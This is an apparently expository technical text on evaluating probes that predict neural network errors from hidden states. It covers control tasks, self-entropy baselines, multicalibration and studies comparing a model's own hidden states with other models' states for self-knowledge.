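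Each shuffle has to repeat the whole procedure, including the search over layers, so that the shuffled scores contain the same selection effect as the real score. Otherwise the experimenter compares the best score from 32 layers on the real data with the score of a single layer on shuffled data.

She should also shuffle whole months rather than individual days, because shuffling days would destroy the similarity between consecutive errors and make the shuffled scores vary too little. *Refit the Probe* (2026) exchanges entire series of labels between sequences. On a task with two equally common answers, its shuffled probes had an average accuracy between 0.498 and 0.502.

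### Control tasks

A shuffled-label test cannot detect a probe that memorises, because memorising shuffled labels does not help on new cases. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for memorising in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can solve this task only by identifying the word and remembering its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

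A linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units had 97.3 percent on the real task but 92.8 percent on the control task, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Reducing the MLP to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real task. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2 percent against 96.6, but lower selectivity, 26.0 points against 31.4.

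For an error probe on tokens, experimenters can assign each distinct token a random error size. If the probe predicts these nearly as well as the real errors, its real score may come from memorizing which tokens tend to be hard. Experimenters can build similar controls for other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written reasoning will help the model when it answers directly. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could succeed by using position alone. One control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, so a probe can still use that shortcut. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another.

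*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its method, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48 percent on a part-of-speech control task. It was the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A hidden state that makes the word easy to identify helps any probe with the control task, so low selectivity, though a reason to suspect memorising, also depends on the hidden states.

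### A probe for physics shortcuts

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, used many of these methods and still could not settle their main comparison. They wrote 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail. In one family, the problem is to find the kinetic energy of a moving object, and the irrelevant detail is the floor area of the laboratory. They used a computer algebra program to verify that the detail could not affect the answer. They called a family sensitive if changing the detail lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, which divides the probability by at least about 1.65. They fixed this threshold before training any probe.

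Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was sensitive on 70 of the 140 families in the main set. The effect tended to be largest when the irrelevant number was close to the correct answer. A sensitivity probe has the same statistical problem as a correctness probe, although sensitivity differs from error size because a model can become less confident and still answer correctly.

The main probe read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, averaged over the four versions. Mishra and colleagues tested it on 135 families, 70 sensitive and 65 stable, each time training on 134 and scoring the one left out. Its AUROC was 0.760, with an interval from 0.675 to 0.838. The closest baseline that didn't use hidden states was a classifier trained on the same labels using the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. It scored 0.727. The probe's advantage was 0.033, with an interval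 from −0.074 to +0.141 in a paired bootstrap over families.

The probe was ahead in 72 percent of the resamples, which is weak evidence, because a probe no better than the entropy classifier would do at least that well more than a quarter of the time. Mishra and colleagues describe the two as "on par", but the interval is also consistent with the probe being better by 0.14 or worse by 0.07. At this level of noise, detecting a true advantage of 0.033 with 80 percent power would take about 2,900 families. The probe had the better Brier score, 0.204 against 0.214, but it missed more of the sensitive families, 71 percent against 64 percent, when both methods flagged 10 percent of the stable ones.

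Adding hidden states to a model built from nine simpler measurements raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. The interval for this gain, from −0.001 to +0.137, just includes zero.

The interval for the probe's advantage also leaves out some sources of error. Mishra and colleagues chose layer 18 because it was the best of 28 layers on the same families, and they did not adjust for that choice. A separate run that compared thresholds gave an AUROC of 0.731 at the same threshold, so two analyses of these data differed by almost as much as the probe and the method it was compared with. The training data also contained close relatives, built from similar templates, of 71 percent of the test families.

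The researchers tested the probe on new subjects by holding out whole areas of physics, such as thermodynamics. The AUROC was 0.750, compared with an average of 0.734 when they shuffled the labels, and they concluded that they had not established generalisation. If shuffling removes the link between hidden states and sensitivity, the shuffled average should be near 0.5. An average of 0.734 suggests that most of the link survived, perhaps because of what they shuffled, so this test provides little evidence for or against generalisation.

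They also disabled four of the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and this removed the sensitivity in a set of 20 families. When they added the probe's direction to the hidden states of 30 stable families, at most 37 percent of those families became sensitive.

Finally, they tested a probe with fixed weights on 15 families written after it was trained. Its AUROC was 0.820, higher than on the original families. Five of the new families had an irrelevant quantity in the same units as the answer, and two of these were sensitive. The other ten restated a quantity in different units, and eight of these were sensitive. The probe generally scored these ten higher, which was enough to rank most pairs correctly. There are 50 pairs of a sensitive and a stable family. In 28 of them, the two families are of different types, and the probe ranked 26 of those pairs correctly.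 In the other 22, both families are of the same type, and it ranked 15 correctly (68 percent), which is hard to tell from guessing with so few families.

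## Comparing the probe with the network's own uncertainty estimate

Mishra and colleagues' probe did not clearly outperform a classifier that used only the entropy of the network's output. Any error probe for a classification network can be compared with a baseline of this kind, because the network's output probabilities imply an expected loss.

If a network gives rain a probability of 0.7, its squared loss is 0.09 when it rains and 0.49 when it stays dry. If the 0.7 is right, the loss averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. This average is the self-entropy estimate, the loss to expect if the network's probabilities are right. For squared loss it equals p(1 − p), where p is the stated probability. For log loss, as Gollakota and colleagues note, it is the Shannon entropy, which is 0.61 at p = 0.7.

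Calculating this estimate takes no hidden states, no true outcomes and no training. Gollakota and colleagues therefore use it as the baseline for any predictor of a network's loss, and measure the predictor's advantage over it:

advantage = mean of (loss − self-entropy estimate)² − mean of (loss − predicted loss)²

The advantage is negative if the predictor does worse than the self-entropy estimate. R² makes a similar comparison with the constant guess.

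### Two kinds of day with the same forecast

Suppose the network gives rain a probability of 0.7 on every day in the test set. Half of the days have a west wind, and it rains on 90 percent of them. The other half have an east wind, and it rains on 50 percent of those. It rains on 70 percent of all days, so the network is calibrated overall, and its self-entropy estimate is 0.21 every day. But its average loss is 0.13 on days with a west wind and 0.29 on days with an east wind.

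A probe that distinguishes the winds predicts losses of 0.13 and 0.29. Both differ from 0.21 by 0.08, so the probe's advantage is 0.08², or 0.0064. The daily losses of 0.09 and 0.49 have a variance of 0.0336, so the probe's R² is about 0.19.

This success exposes a fault in the forecasts. The network could have given probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, which would have lowered its average loss from 0.21 to 0.17. The experimenter can even calculate the better forecasts from the probe's predictions:

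better probability = p + (predicted loss − p(1 − p)) / (1 − 2p)

For a west wind this is 0.7 + (−0.08)/(−0.4), or 0.9. With the corrected forecasts, the self-entropy estimates are 0.09 and 0.25, which equal the average losses, so the probe no longer has an advantage. But a probe that separates the winds would still have an R² of 0.18. The R² is almost the same whether the network ignores the wind or uses it fully, so only comparing the probe with the self-entropy estimate can show whether the output leaves information unused.

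The unused information, wind direction, is unlikely to be an entry of the last hidden layer. Training on log loss makes the signed errors uncorrelated with those entries, but here the errors would be correlated with wind direction, averaging +0.2 with a west wind and −0.2 with an east wind. The wind direction could be decodable from an earlier layer, or only by a nonlinear probe. The test days could also differ from the training days.

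### What a loss predictor can read

Gollakota and colleagues rank loss predictors by the information they receive. If a predictor estimates the loss better than the network's own uncertainty estimate does, the network's probabilities are faulty, and the kind of fault differs with the predictor's level in the ranking.

| What the predictor reads | Example | What an advantage reveals |
|---|---|---|
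| The output alone | A recalibrated version of the output | The network is miscalibrated |
| The output and the input | A regression on the weather readings | It is miscalibrated on a group that the input identifies |
| The output, the input and an internal representation | A probe on the hidden state | It is miscalibrated on a group that the hidden state identifies |
| The output, the input and an external representation | A regression on another model's activations or a doctor's notes | It is miscalibrated on a group that the extra information identifies |

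The network computes its hidden states from the input, so a powerful enough predictor given the input could recompute them. Hidden states therefore help mainly when the predictor is much simpler than the network, as a linear probe is. External representations can contain facts that the input lacks. For example, a hospital using a network that screens X-rays may also have the patient's medical history, and could use it to predict the network's losses better than any probe on the hidden states.

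An ordinary error probe takes only the hidden state as input. A linear probe fits p(1 − p) badly, because it is a curve that peaks at p = 0.5 and falls on both sides. The probe could therefore predict the loss less accurately than the self-entropy estimate, even if the hidden state contains extra information about the loss. The experimenter can avoid this by giving the probe the self-entropy estimate as an additional input, or by fitting the probe to the difference between the loss and that estimate.

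### Advantage and multicalibration

Calibration in the ordinary sense is an average over all inputs with the same stated probability, so the rain forecasts pass. Multicalibration, a notion from research on fairness, requires calibration within many overlapping groups as well. To measure it, we choose a set of weighting functions c, each of which gives every input a weight between −1 and 1. If y is the outcome (1 or 0), then

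multicalibration error = largest absolute value of the mean of (y − p)·c, over all c in the set

For the rain forecasts, a function that is 1 on west-wind days and 0 on other days gives a mean of 0.1, whereas any function of p alone gives 0.

The main theorem of Gollakota and colleagues links this error to the advantage. Let F be a set of possible loss predictors, and let F′ also include blends of each predictor with the self-entropy estimate. For a suitable set of weighting functions built from F,

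½ × (largest advantage in F) ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage in F′)

The proof begins with an identity for proper losses, which are losses that an honest probability minimises on average. Squared loss and log loss are both proper. If H(p) is the self-entropy estimate and H′(p) its slope, then

loss = H(p) + (y − p)·H′(p)

For squared loss, H′(p) is 1 − 2p. The self-entropy estimate therefore misses the loss by r = (y − p)·H′(p), which is the signed error of the probability multiplied by a known number. Let d be the difference between the probe's prediction and the self-entropy estimate. Expanding the squares in the definition of the advantage gives

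advantage = 2 × mean of r·d − mean of d²

Since d² is never negative, a probe with an advantage of α must have a mean r·d of at least α/2. r·d is the signed error y − p multiplied by a weighting function, H′(p)·d, that depends only on what the probe reads. The probe has therefore identified where the network is miscalibrated.

Conversely, suppose a function d takes values between −1 and 1, and the mean of r·d is β. Adding βd to the self-entropy estimate gives an advantage of 2β² minus β² times the mean of d². This is at least β², because d² is at most 1. The argument is the one ARC used for signed errors, with the loss as the quantity to estimate.

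If d is −1 for a west wind and +1 for an east wind, β is 0.08, and the probe achieved exactly the guaranteed advantage of 0.0064. In general the two bounds are far apart. A multicalibration error of 0.01 guarantees an advantage of only 0.0001, which would be too small to detect on most test sets.

The theorem covers yes-or-no outcomes and losses between 0 and 1. Log loss can be arbitrarily large, so the theorem applies to it only if there are limits on how extreme the probabilities can be. Under these conditions, a probe that beats the self-entropy estimate shows that the hidden states contain information that the output should have used. This doesn't show that the network "knows" when it will be wrong, because the information is missing from the output, which is the network's only expression of uncertainty.

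### The blind spot at one half

For squared loss, the slope H′(p) is zero at p = 0.5, so the loss there is 0.25 whatever the outcome. A network could predict a 0.5 probability of rain on two kinds of day with actual rain rates of 0.9 and 0.1. This would be a gross failure of multicalibration, but no probe could predict the loss better by separating the two kinds of day.

Probabilities near 0.5 are nearly as uninformative. At p = 0.55, groups whose true rates are 0.2 above and below the forecast have average losses only 0.02 on either side of the self-entropy estimate. Separating them gives an advantage of 0.0004, a sixteenth of the advantage at 0.7. If every output were 0.55, the R² would still be 0.16, because the losses also vary less. In a mixed test set, however, outputs far from 0.5 dominate both the advantage and the R². So a probe with no advantage is weak evidence that the network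 uses its information well at probabilities near 0.5.

### Experiments on tabular data

Gollakota and colleagues tested the link on two public datasets, one about credit defaults and the other about a bank's marketing calls. They trained six types of classifier and fitted four types of loss predictor to each, including decision trees and small neural networks. The loss predictors received the input and the classifier's output, but no hidden states. The researchers measured multicalibration by the highest smoothed expected calibration error among subgroups defined by features such as occupation, education and gender, using 13 subgroups in one dataset and 15 in the other.

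The loss predictors had a larger advantage over classifiers with larger multicalibration errors. For the three poorly calibrated types (naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees), the advantage was also larger in the subgroups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, it was negligible even within subgroups.

The theorem guarantees some connection. The experiments show that off-the-shelf regressions can find the faults in practice, and that a neural network trained in the ordinary way on a small tabular dataset may have few of them. They do not show whether hidden states would have revealed more, or whether the networks would have done as well on data unlike their training data.

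### Recalibrating the output first

A predictor can also beat the self-entropy estimate without distinguishing between inputs. Suppose a network gives rain a probability of 0.9 every day, and it rains on 70 percent of days. The self-entropy estimate is 0.09, but the average loss is 0.25. A probe that predicts 0.25 every day has an R² of 0, but its advantage is 0.0256, four times that of the wind probe.

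To rule out this kind of success, the experimenter should first recalibrate the network's output on validation days, replacing each predicted probability with the observed frequency among similar predictions. Any advantage the probe still has must come largely from distinguishing inputs to which the network gave similar probabilities.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that recalibration does little for that second task. The paper studies classifiers that decline to answer when a confidence score is low. If the score ranked every right answer above every wrong one, a network that is right on 80 percent of inputs could answer all of those and make no mistakes. Real classifiers fall short of this partly because their scores rank the answers badly. A monotone recalibration raises or lowers the scores without changing their order,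 so it can't correct the ranking. In the paper's experiments, the common method of temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant, improved calibration but not ranking. Scores that used richer features of the input improved the ranking. In the rain example, every recalibration of the output leaves the two kinds of day tied at 0.7, while a probe can separate them.

### Built-in loss predictors and regression networks

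The theorem also applies to two-headed networks, which have one output for the prediction and another for the expected loss. For a classifier, at the end of training, either the loss head is little better than the self-entropy estimate, or the prediction head is not using some of the available information. Gollakota and colleagues point out that the first outcome is better. The loss head could still help during training by revealing where the predictions are miscalibrated. A discriminator helps to train an image generator in a similar way, and ideally it can no longer distinguish real images from generated ones at the end.

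The weather network that forecasts temperatures has no self-entropy estimate. For a yes-or-no outcome, the mean determines the variance, so a probability of 0.7 implies an expected squared loss of 0.21, but a temperature forecast of 14 degrees is compatible with any variance. A probe on such a network can therefore predict the size of the errors without revealing any fault in the forecasts. In the earlier example, where the errors were ±1 degree in calm weather and ±4 degrees in unsettled weather, no correction to the forecasts would have helped.

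In image segmentation, a network outlines the objects in a picture. Gollakota and colleagues mention this as another task in which a prediction may come without a loss estimate. AlphaFold's confidence head seems useful for the same reason, since one can't tell from a list of atomic coordinates how accurate it is.

For a plain regression network, the nearest equivalent of the output-only baseline is a regression of the error size on the forecast. This would detect, for example, that the network makes larger errors when it forecasts extreme temperatures. If the network also outputs a variance, that variance is its self-entropy estimate for squared error, and a probe should have to predict the squared error better than the variance does.

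### Per-token loss in language models

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so it has a self-entropy estimate for every token it processes. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, by the independent researcher Thomas Carmichael, asks how much a probe on a middle layer can add to what the output already expresses about the log loss. His measure is the partial correlation. With a single control z, the partial correlation of x and y is

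(r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

where r_xy is the ordinary correlation of x and y, and so on. Suppose a probe's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the loss. The model's confidence has a correlation of −0.7 with the score and −0.6 with the loss. The partial correlation is then (0.5 − 0.42)/0.57, or 0.14, so most of the original 0.5 was due to confidence.

Carmichael uses two main controls, the highest probability the model gives to any next token and the norm of the hidden state. On Wikipedia text, he fits a regression of the loss on these controls. He then labels each token by whether its loss is above or below the regression's prediction, and trains a linear probe to predict the label. His scores measure how well the probe ranks tokens, and can't be converted into an R² for the loss.

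For three of the models, he compared several sets of controls:

| Controls | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Highest probability and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| The same plus entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

The norm made almost no difference for GPT-2. Across 14 models, the two main controls removed an average of 60.3 percent of the raw correlation (range 43.8 to 75.8 percent). An uncontrolled probe score for a language model's loss therefore mostly reflects information available in the model's output.

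Even the 60.3 percent is probably too low, because the network's own estimate of its log loss is the entropy of its output distribution, not the highest probability. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.6. The expected log loss is 0.67 if a single other token has the remaining 0.4, but 3.44 if a thousand tokens share it equally. A probe that distinguishes these cases predicts the loss well even after controlling for the highest probability, but it has only detected the shape of the output distribution. Adding entropy to the controls raises the removed share to 59 percent for GPT-2 and 84 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B.

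Some of the correlation remains. When Carmichael shuffled the labels for GPT-2 ten times, the probes' correlation averaged 0.014, compared with 0.292 for the real labels. Across twenty probes with different random starting weights, the correlation had a standard deviation of 0.001, but that figure doesn't include the variation between texts. For Qwen 2.5 7B, resampling whole documents gave an interval from 0.215 to 0.270.

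The GPT-2 probe's direction is almost perpendicular to the directions in which the hidden states vary most. The ten largest principal directions account for only 3.7 percent of it. Reducing the hidden states to their largest principal directions, or using a heavy ridge penalty, would therefore probably remove most of the probe's signal.

### Whether the last layer contains the same information

The output might still contain the probe's information in a form that neither the highest probability nor the entropy captures. To test this, Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict the loss from the last layer's activations and added its predictions to the two main controls. He calls the remaining partial correlation the output-controlled residual. For GPT-2, it was 0.140, about half the 0.288 measured without the extra control.

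A positive residual suggests that the middle layer contains information about the loss that is harder to find in the last layer. But the small network limits this test. GPT-2's entropy depends on the probabilities of about 50,000 tokens, and a network with 64 hidden units may approximate it poorly. Making the network up to eight times wider did not change the result for Qwen 2.5 7B. Adding the entropy itself to these controls would have been a more direct test.

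None of these controls excludes the possibility that the probe detects difficult text, which a different model's hidden states might reveal equally well.

### The Pythia models

The Pythia models share the same training data and general training recipe, so they allow a comparison between architectures. In the table, "deduplicated" marks a model retrained on the data with repeated documents removed.

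| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Partial correlation | Output-controlled residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, deduplicated | 24 | 16 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

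The three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads have by far the lowest scores. Carmichael concludes that, for a given training recipe, the architecture determines whether a model keeps this information. He leaves the deduplicated model out of his significance test. Of the 28 ways to pick two of the eight sizes, the remaining two models with this architecture have the largest gap from the rest, which gives a p-value of 1/28, or 0.036. But the two lowest scores always form the pair with the largest gap, so the test is valid only if he chose this architecture before seeing the scores. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also match each other in layers and heads, so the chance that the two lowest scores fall on a matching pair is 2/28, about 7 percent.

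The deduplicated model is better evidence because it repeats the low score in a separate training run. But scores also fluctuate during training. The 1.4B model scored 0.314 early on, 0.113 at step 32,000, 0.214 at step 64,000 and 0.106 at the end. The 1B model dropped to 0.134 at step 16,000 and then recovered. Architecture does not determine the score across training recipes either. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same numbers of layers, heads and hidden-state entries, but they scored 0.313 and 0.093.

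A low partial correlation could mean either that the hidden states have lost the information, which is how Carmichael interprets it, or that the output already uses everything the hidden states contain, as a well-trained classifier should according to the theorem. In both cases a probe wouldn't help catch the model's confident errors, but only the first would be a defect in the model. The 1.4B model's final predictions were better than the 1B model's, but that is expected from its size, so it doesn't help decide between the two explanations.

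The training method may also have missed a signal in the hidden states. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe trained on Wikipedia text scored 0.191 when applied to C4, a collection of web pages, while a probe trained on C4 itself scored −0.029. The C4 probe could have used the same coefficients as the Wikipedia probe, so the hidden states contained the information and training failed to find it. The same happened with most of the other models. Carmichael suggests that web text produces noisier labels. A similar failure is hard to rule out for the low scores on Wikipedia text, although nonlinear probes did not reach the other models' scores there.

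### Examples per dimension

An experimenter can mistake a shortage of training data for a lack of information in the hidden states, even when the results look precise. Carmichael varied the training set for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, whose hidden states have 896 entries, from 150 to 1,000 tokens per entry. The partial correlation stayed between 0.145 and 0.153 up to 450 tokens per entry, then rose to 0.215 at 600, 0.232 at 800 and 0.248 at 1,000. With the smallest training set, about 134,000 tokens, the scores were much too low, yet their standard deviation across probes with different starting weights was only 0.005.

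Carmichael used 350 tokens per entry for most other models, which would have been too few for Qwen 2.5 0.5B. For Pythia 410M, with 1,024 entries, that comes to about 358,000 tokens, and Qwen still had a low score at about 403,000. Carmichael reports that the low-scoring models still scored low with ample data, and GPT-2 did well with only 270,000 tokens. The amount needed varies between models, so testing each low-scoring model with several amounts of data would be more convincing than using a fixed number of tokens per entry.

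### From next tokens to wrong answers

A model can have a high log loss on a Wikipedia token without making a mistake in the ordinary sense, since several continuations may be reasonable. Carmichael therefore also applied the Wikipedia probes, without further training, to three question-answering tests: SQuAD (reading comprehension), MedQA (medical exam questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). For three models, he averaged the probe's scores over the tokens of each answer and flagged the 20 percent of answers whose averages most strongly suggested an error. He did the same with the model's confidence, then counted the wrong answers that only the probe had flagged. These made up between 10.9 and 13.4 percent of all wrong answers in seven of the nine combinations of model and test, and 6.6 and 4.1 percent in the other two.

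Random flags would also catch some errors that confidence misses, so a figure of about one in eight does not by itself show that the probe is useful. In the next-token task with GPT-2, where Carmichael counted any loss above the median as an error, random flags would catch 13.0 percent of the errors while confidence missed them, compared with 14.9 percent for the probe. Llama 3.1 8B reached 12.0 percent on the same task despite its very low partial correlation.

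He acknowledges that he did not calculate a random baseline for the question-answering tests, but we can estimate one for MedQA. Qwen 2.5 7B got about 40 percent of those questions wrong. If every answer flagged for low confidence was wrong, those flags caught half of the errors, and flagging a fifth of the answers at random would catch a fifth of the remaining errors, or 10 percent of all errors. If the confidence flags were no better than chance, random flags would catch another 16 percent. The probe's 13.4 percent lies between these figures, so it is not evidence that the probe did better than chance.

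On TruthfulQA, Carmichael also looked separately at fluent falsehoods that the models had asserted with high confidence, the errors for which a user would most want a second opinion. The probes' AUROCs were 0.499, 0.556 and 0.568.

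## Telling self-knowledge from question difficulty

A probe can predict a network's errors better than the network's own uncertainty estimate and still reveal little that is specific to that network. Suppose a network forecasts tomorrow's temperature from the past week's readings. If those readings vary widely, tomorrow's temperature is hard for any forecaster to predict. A hidden state that encodes the readings also encodes how much they vary, so a probe on it can predict the network's errors, and might predict another network's errors about as well. Self-knowledge would have to include something specific to the network, such as a weakness on foggy days because it saw few of them in training.

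To test whether a probe detects self-knowledge beyond question difficulty, an experimenter can compare it with predictors that have no access to the network's hidden states, or compare several answers to the same question.

### Predicting errors from the input alone

*MetaErr* gives an example of a competing predictor that has no access to the base network's hidden states. The base network, GoogLeNet, classifies photographs, and a second network, ResNet50, learns from a held-out set of the same photographs which ones GoogLeNet classified correctly. ResNet50 can then predict whether GoogLeNet will classify a new photograph correctly from the photograph alone, without running GoogLeNet.

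The published scores are too high to rely on. The base network was right on 64.08 percent of the test images in one dataset, so if we keep 70 percent of the images, at most 64.08/70, or 91.54 percent, of them can be right. The paper reports 91.51 percent for the images that the second network ranked highest, which would make its ranking almost perfect. For a version that also uses the base network's confidence, it reports 92.54 percent, which is above the maximum possible.

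Comparing the probe with an input-only network is still a useful control, but the result can mislead in both directions. The input-only network is trained on the base network's record of errors, so it can learn that this network does badly on foggy days without access to its hidden states. The probe may therefore have found something specific to the base network even if the input-only network predicts errors equally well. If the probe predicts them better, the only reason may be that the base network was trained on far more data than the input-only network.

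### Length, position and other surface features

A weaker baseline uses only a few easily measured features, such as the length of a text, but it can show which shortcut the probe may be taking. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, a single feature was enough to reveal a possible shortcut. The researchers took wrong answers to hard mathematics problems from two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and tried to find the step at which the reasoning became unrecoverable. They divided the reasoning into steps of at least 400 tokens, restarted the model several times from many of these steps, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They defined the failing step as the first one from which the success rate was at most 10 percent and never recovered.

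Failing steps tend to come late in the reasoning. The median failing step was 70 percent of the way through for the smaller model and 75 percent for the larger. The researchers therefore compared a probe with a rule that always picks a step at the same relative position. With the position set to 0.7, the rule picks step 14 in a 21-step trace and scores a hit if the true failing step is anywhere from step 12 to step 16. The probe was trained on labelled failing steps and could read the hidden states of the whole finished trace, but it did not beat the rule on 2,289 held-out cases from the smaller model in any of ten training runs.

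The hidden states probably contain information beyond length, since an average of five such probes beat the length rule under one of two weightings of the training loss. The labels are also noisy because they rest on only 4 to 16 restarts per step, and nobody knows how high a perfect predictor could score against them. But without the length rule for comparison, a reader might have taken the probe's hits as evidence that the hidden states encode the moment of failure.

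A correctness probe scored the failing step lower than other steps. A general drift in scores as the reasoning goes on could explain this, so the researchers compared each failing step only with steps at a similar relative position (within 0.15) in the same trace. The failing steps still scored lower for the larger model. For the smaller model, which had about a tenth as many cases, the researchers detected no difference.

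They also decided in advance that a probe would count as using the hidden states only if its AUROC exceeded that of the best competitor without hidden states by 0.05, with an interval that excluded zero. In predicting whether the final answer was right, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. Boosted decision trees using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe was reliably better, but by less than the required 0.05. A logistic regression on the same eleven features did worse than the trees, so a purely linear competitor would have exaggerated the probe's advantage.

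### Two answers to the same question

Controlling for surface features accounts only for the kinds of difficulty that the experimenter thought to measure. If a model answers the same question twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, every feature of the question is the same for both answers. A probe that scores the correct answer higher must therefore be using something other than the question's features.

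*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* applies both kinds of control to its probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Its base network has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The network has to decide from given facts and rules whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

On the first set of questions, the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote barely predicted success, with an AUROC of 0.515. Adding the hidden states appeared to raise the AUROC by 0.243. For the second set, 1,164 questions that need three or four steps of deduction, the study added six properties of each question to the baseline. Three of them count the question's facts, rules and variables, and the other three are how long the prompt is, how many steps the proof takes and what the correct option is.

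| Predictor, second set of questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these together | 0.734 |

The hidden states now added only 0.053 (interval −0.006 to 0.109), compared with 0.153 over the token probabilities alone on the same questions. Difficulty therefore seems to account for much of the early signal across questions. The drop does not measure its share, because the method of combining the features also changed between the two comparisons, after the earlier method had given the baseline features almost no weight. One of the six features, the correct option, would also be unknown for a new question. The study included it because the hidden states at 48 tokens already contain it.

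In 73 held-out pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe still scored the right answer higher 74 percent of the time, with an interval from 64 to 83 percent. The token probabilities and question features did so 52 percent of the time.

The probe seems to detect when the model answers hastily. The wrong answer came earlier than the right one in 78 percent of all 237 pairs in the second set. The probe scored the right answer higher in 76 percent of those pairs, but in only 52 percent of the others, which is about chance. This analysis came after the main result, so it is only suggestive. A simple classifier given only the words in the first 48 tokens did as well as the probe, scoring the right answer higher in 75 percent of the 73 pairs. The probe therefore detects more than question difficulty, but much of what it detects is also visible in the text of the model's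 reasoning.

The result has not yet held in other settings. The probe favoured the right answer in 53 percent of pairs on GSM8K school math problems, and in 57 percent on a closely related model. Both intervals include 50 percent, the rate expected by chance.

The within-question comparison also cannot test a probe applied only to the question, because such a probe gives every answer to that question the same score. For example, a probe could detect, before the answer begins, that a model never learned the capital of Burkina Faso. That gap is a fact about the model, but it affects every answer to the question, so the comparison removes it along with the question's difficulty.

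### Another network's hidden states

Gaps of this kind differ between models, so the experimenter can look for them by training a second probe to predict the base network's errors from another network's hidden states. The other network has also learned much about what makes questions hard, so it provides a stronger baseline than a list of surface features.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They recorded each model's hidden states at the last token of a question, at every fifth layer. To predict whether a given model would answer correctly, they fitted one probe to its own hidden states and others to those of the other two models and of an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison. The own-model advantage is the AUROC of the first probe, averaged over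 layers, minus that of the best competitor. Three of the datasets test factual knowledge and two test mathematics.

On the full test sets, only one of the three models, Gemma, had an own-model advantage on facts, and it was small. None had one on mathematics. But Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best predictor of the other models' success, apart from those models' own hidden states, so they probably just represent questions better.

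Ashuach and colleagues argue that this comparison can hide self-knowledge. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematical ones, so a signal in Llama's hidden states about whether Llama knows the answer would also predict Qwen's success most of the time. They therefore trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier compared two models on questions of this kind.

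On these disagreement subsets, the own-model probe did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, closing about 5 percent of the gap between the best competitor's AUROC and a perfect 1. It again had no advantage in mathematics. This difference is plausible because the facts a model has memorised depend on its training, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem may depend mostly on the problem itself. However, the mathematical evidence is uneven, because one of the two datasets left between 142 and 216 questions per pair of models and the other left more than 2,500.

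The disagreement subset is itself biased against the probe on the other model's hidden states. Suppose models A and B agree on 80 of 100 questions, and a probe on B's hidden states predicts B's own success perfectly. As a predictor of A's success, it is right on those 80 questions and wrong on the other 20, so its AUROC on the disagreement subset is 0. A probe on A's hidden states that guessed at random would beat it by 0.5. An own-model advantage can therefore arise because the other model's probe scores below chance, so we also need to know whether the own-model probe does better than guessing.

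It seems to do so only barely. In an analysis that added the larger Qwen3-32B as a competitor, Gemma's advantage on the trivia questions was 0.034, or 6.8 percent of the gap between the competitor's AUROC and 1. That gap must have been about 0.5, so the competitor's AUROC was about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. The same calculation for the other combinations gives own-model AUROCs of roughly 0.50 to 0.57. These averages include early layers, where the advantage was close to zero. The advantage became reliably positive from about layer 10 or 15 and grew with depth, which fits the idea that the signal comes from factual recall. But a misleading signal in the competitor's hidden states could grow with depth in the same way.

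A more direct test would give one probe both models' hidden states and measure, on the full test set, how much better it predicts the model's errors than a probe given only the other model's states. On present evidence, a model's hidden states may contain a little information about which facts it knows that is missing from similar models' hidden states, but this information would barely improve predictions of errors on ordinary questions.

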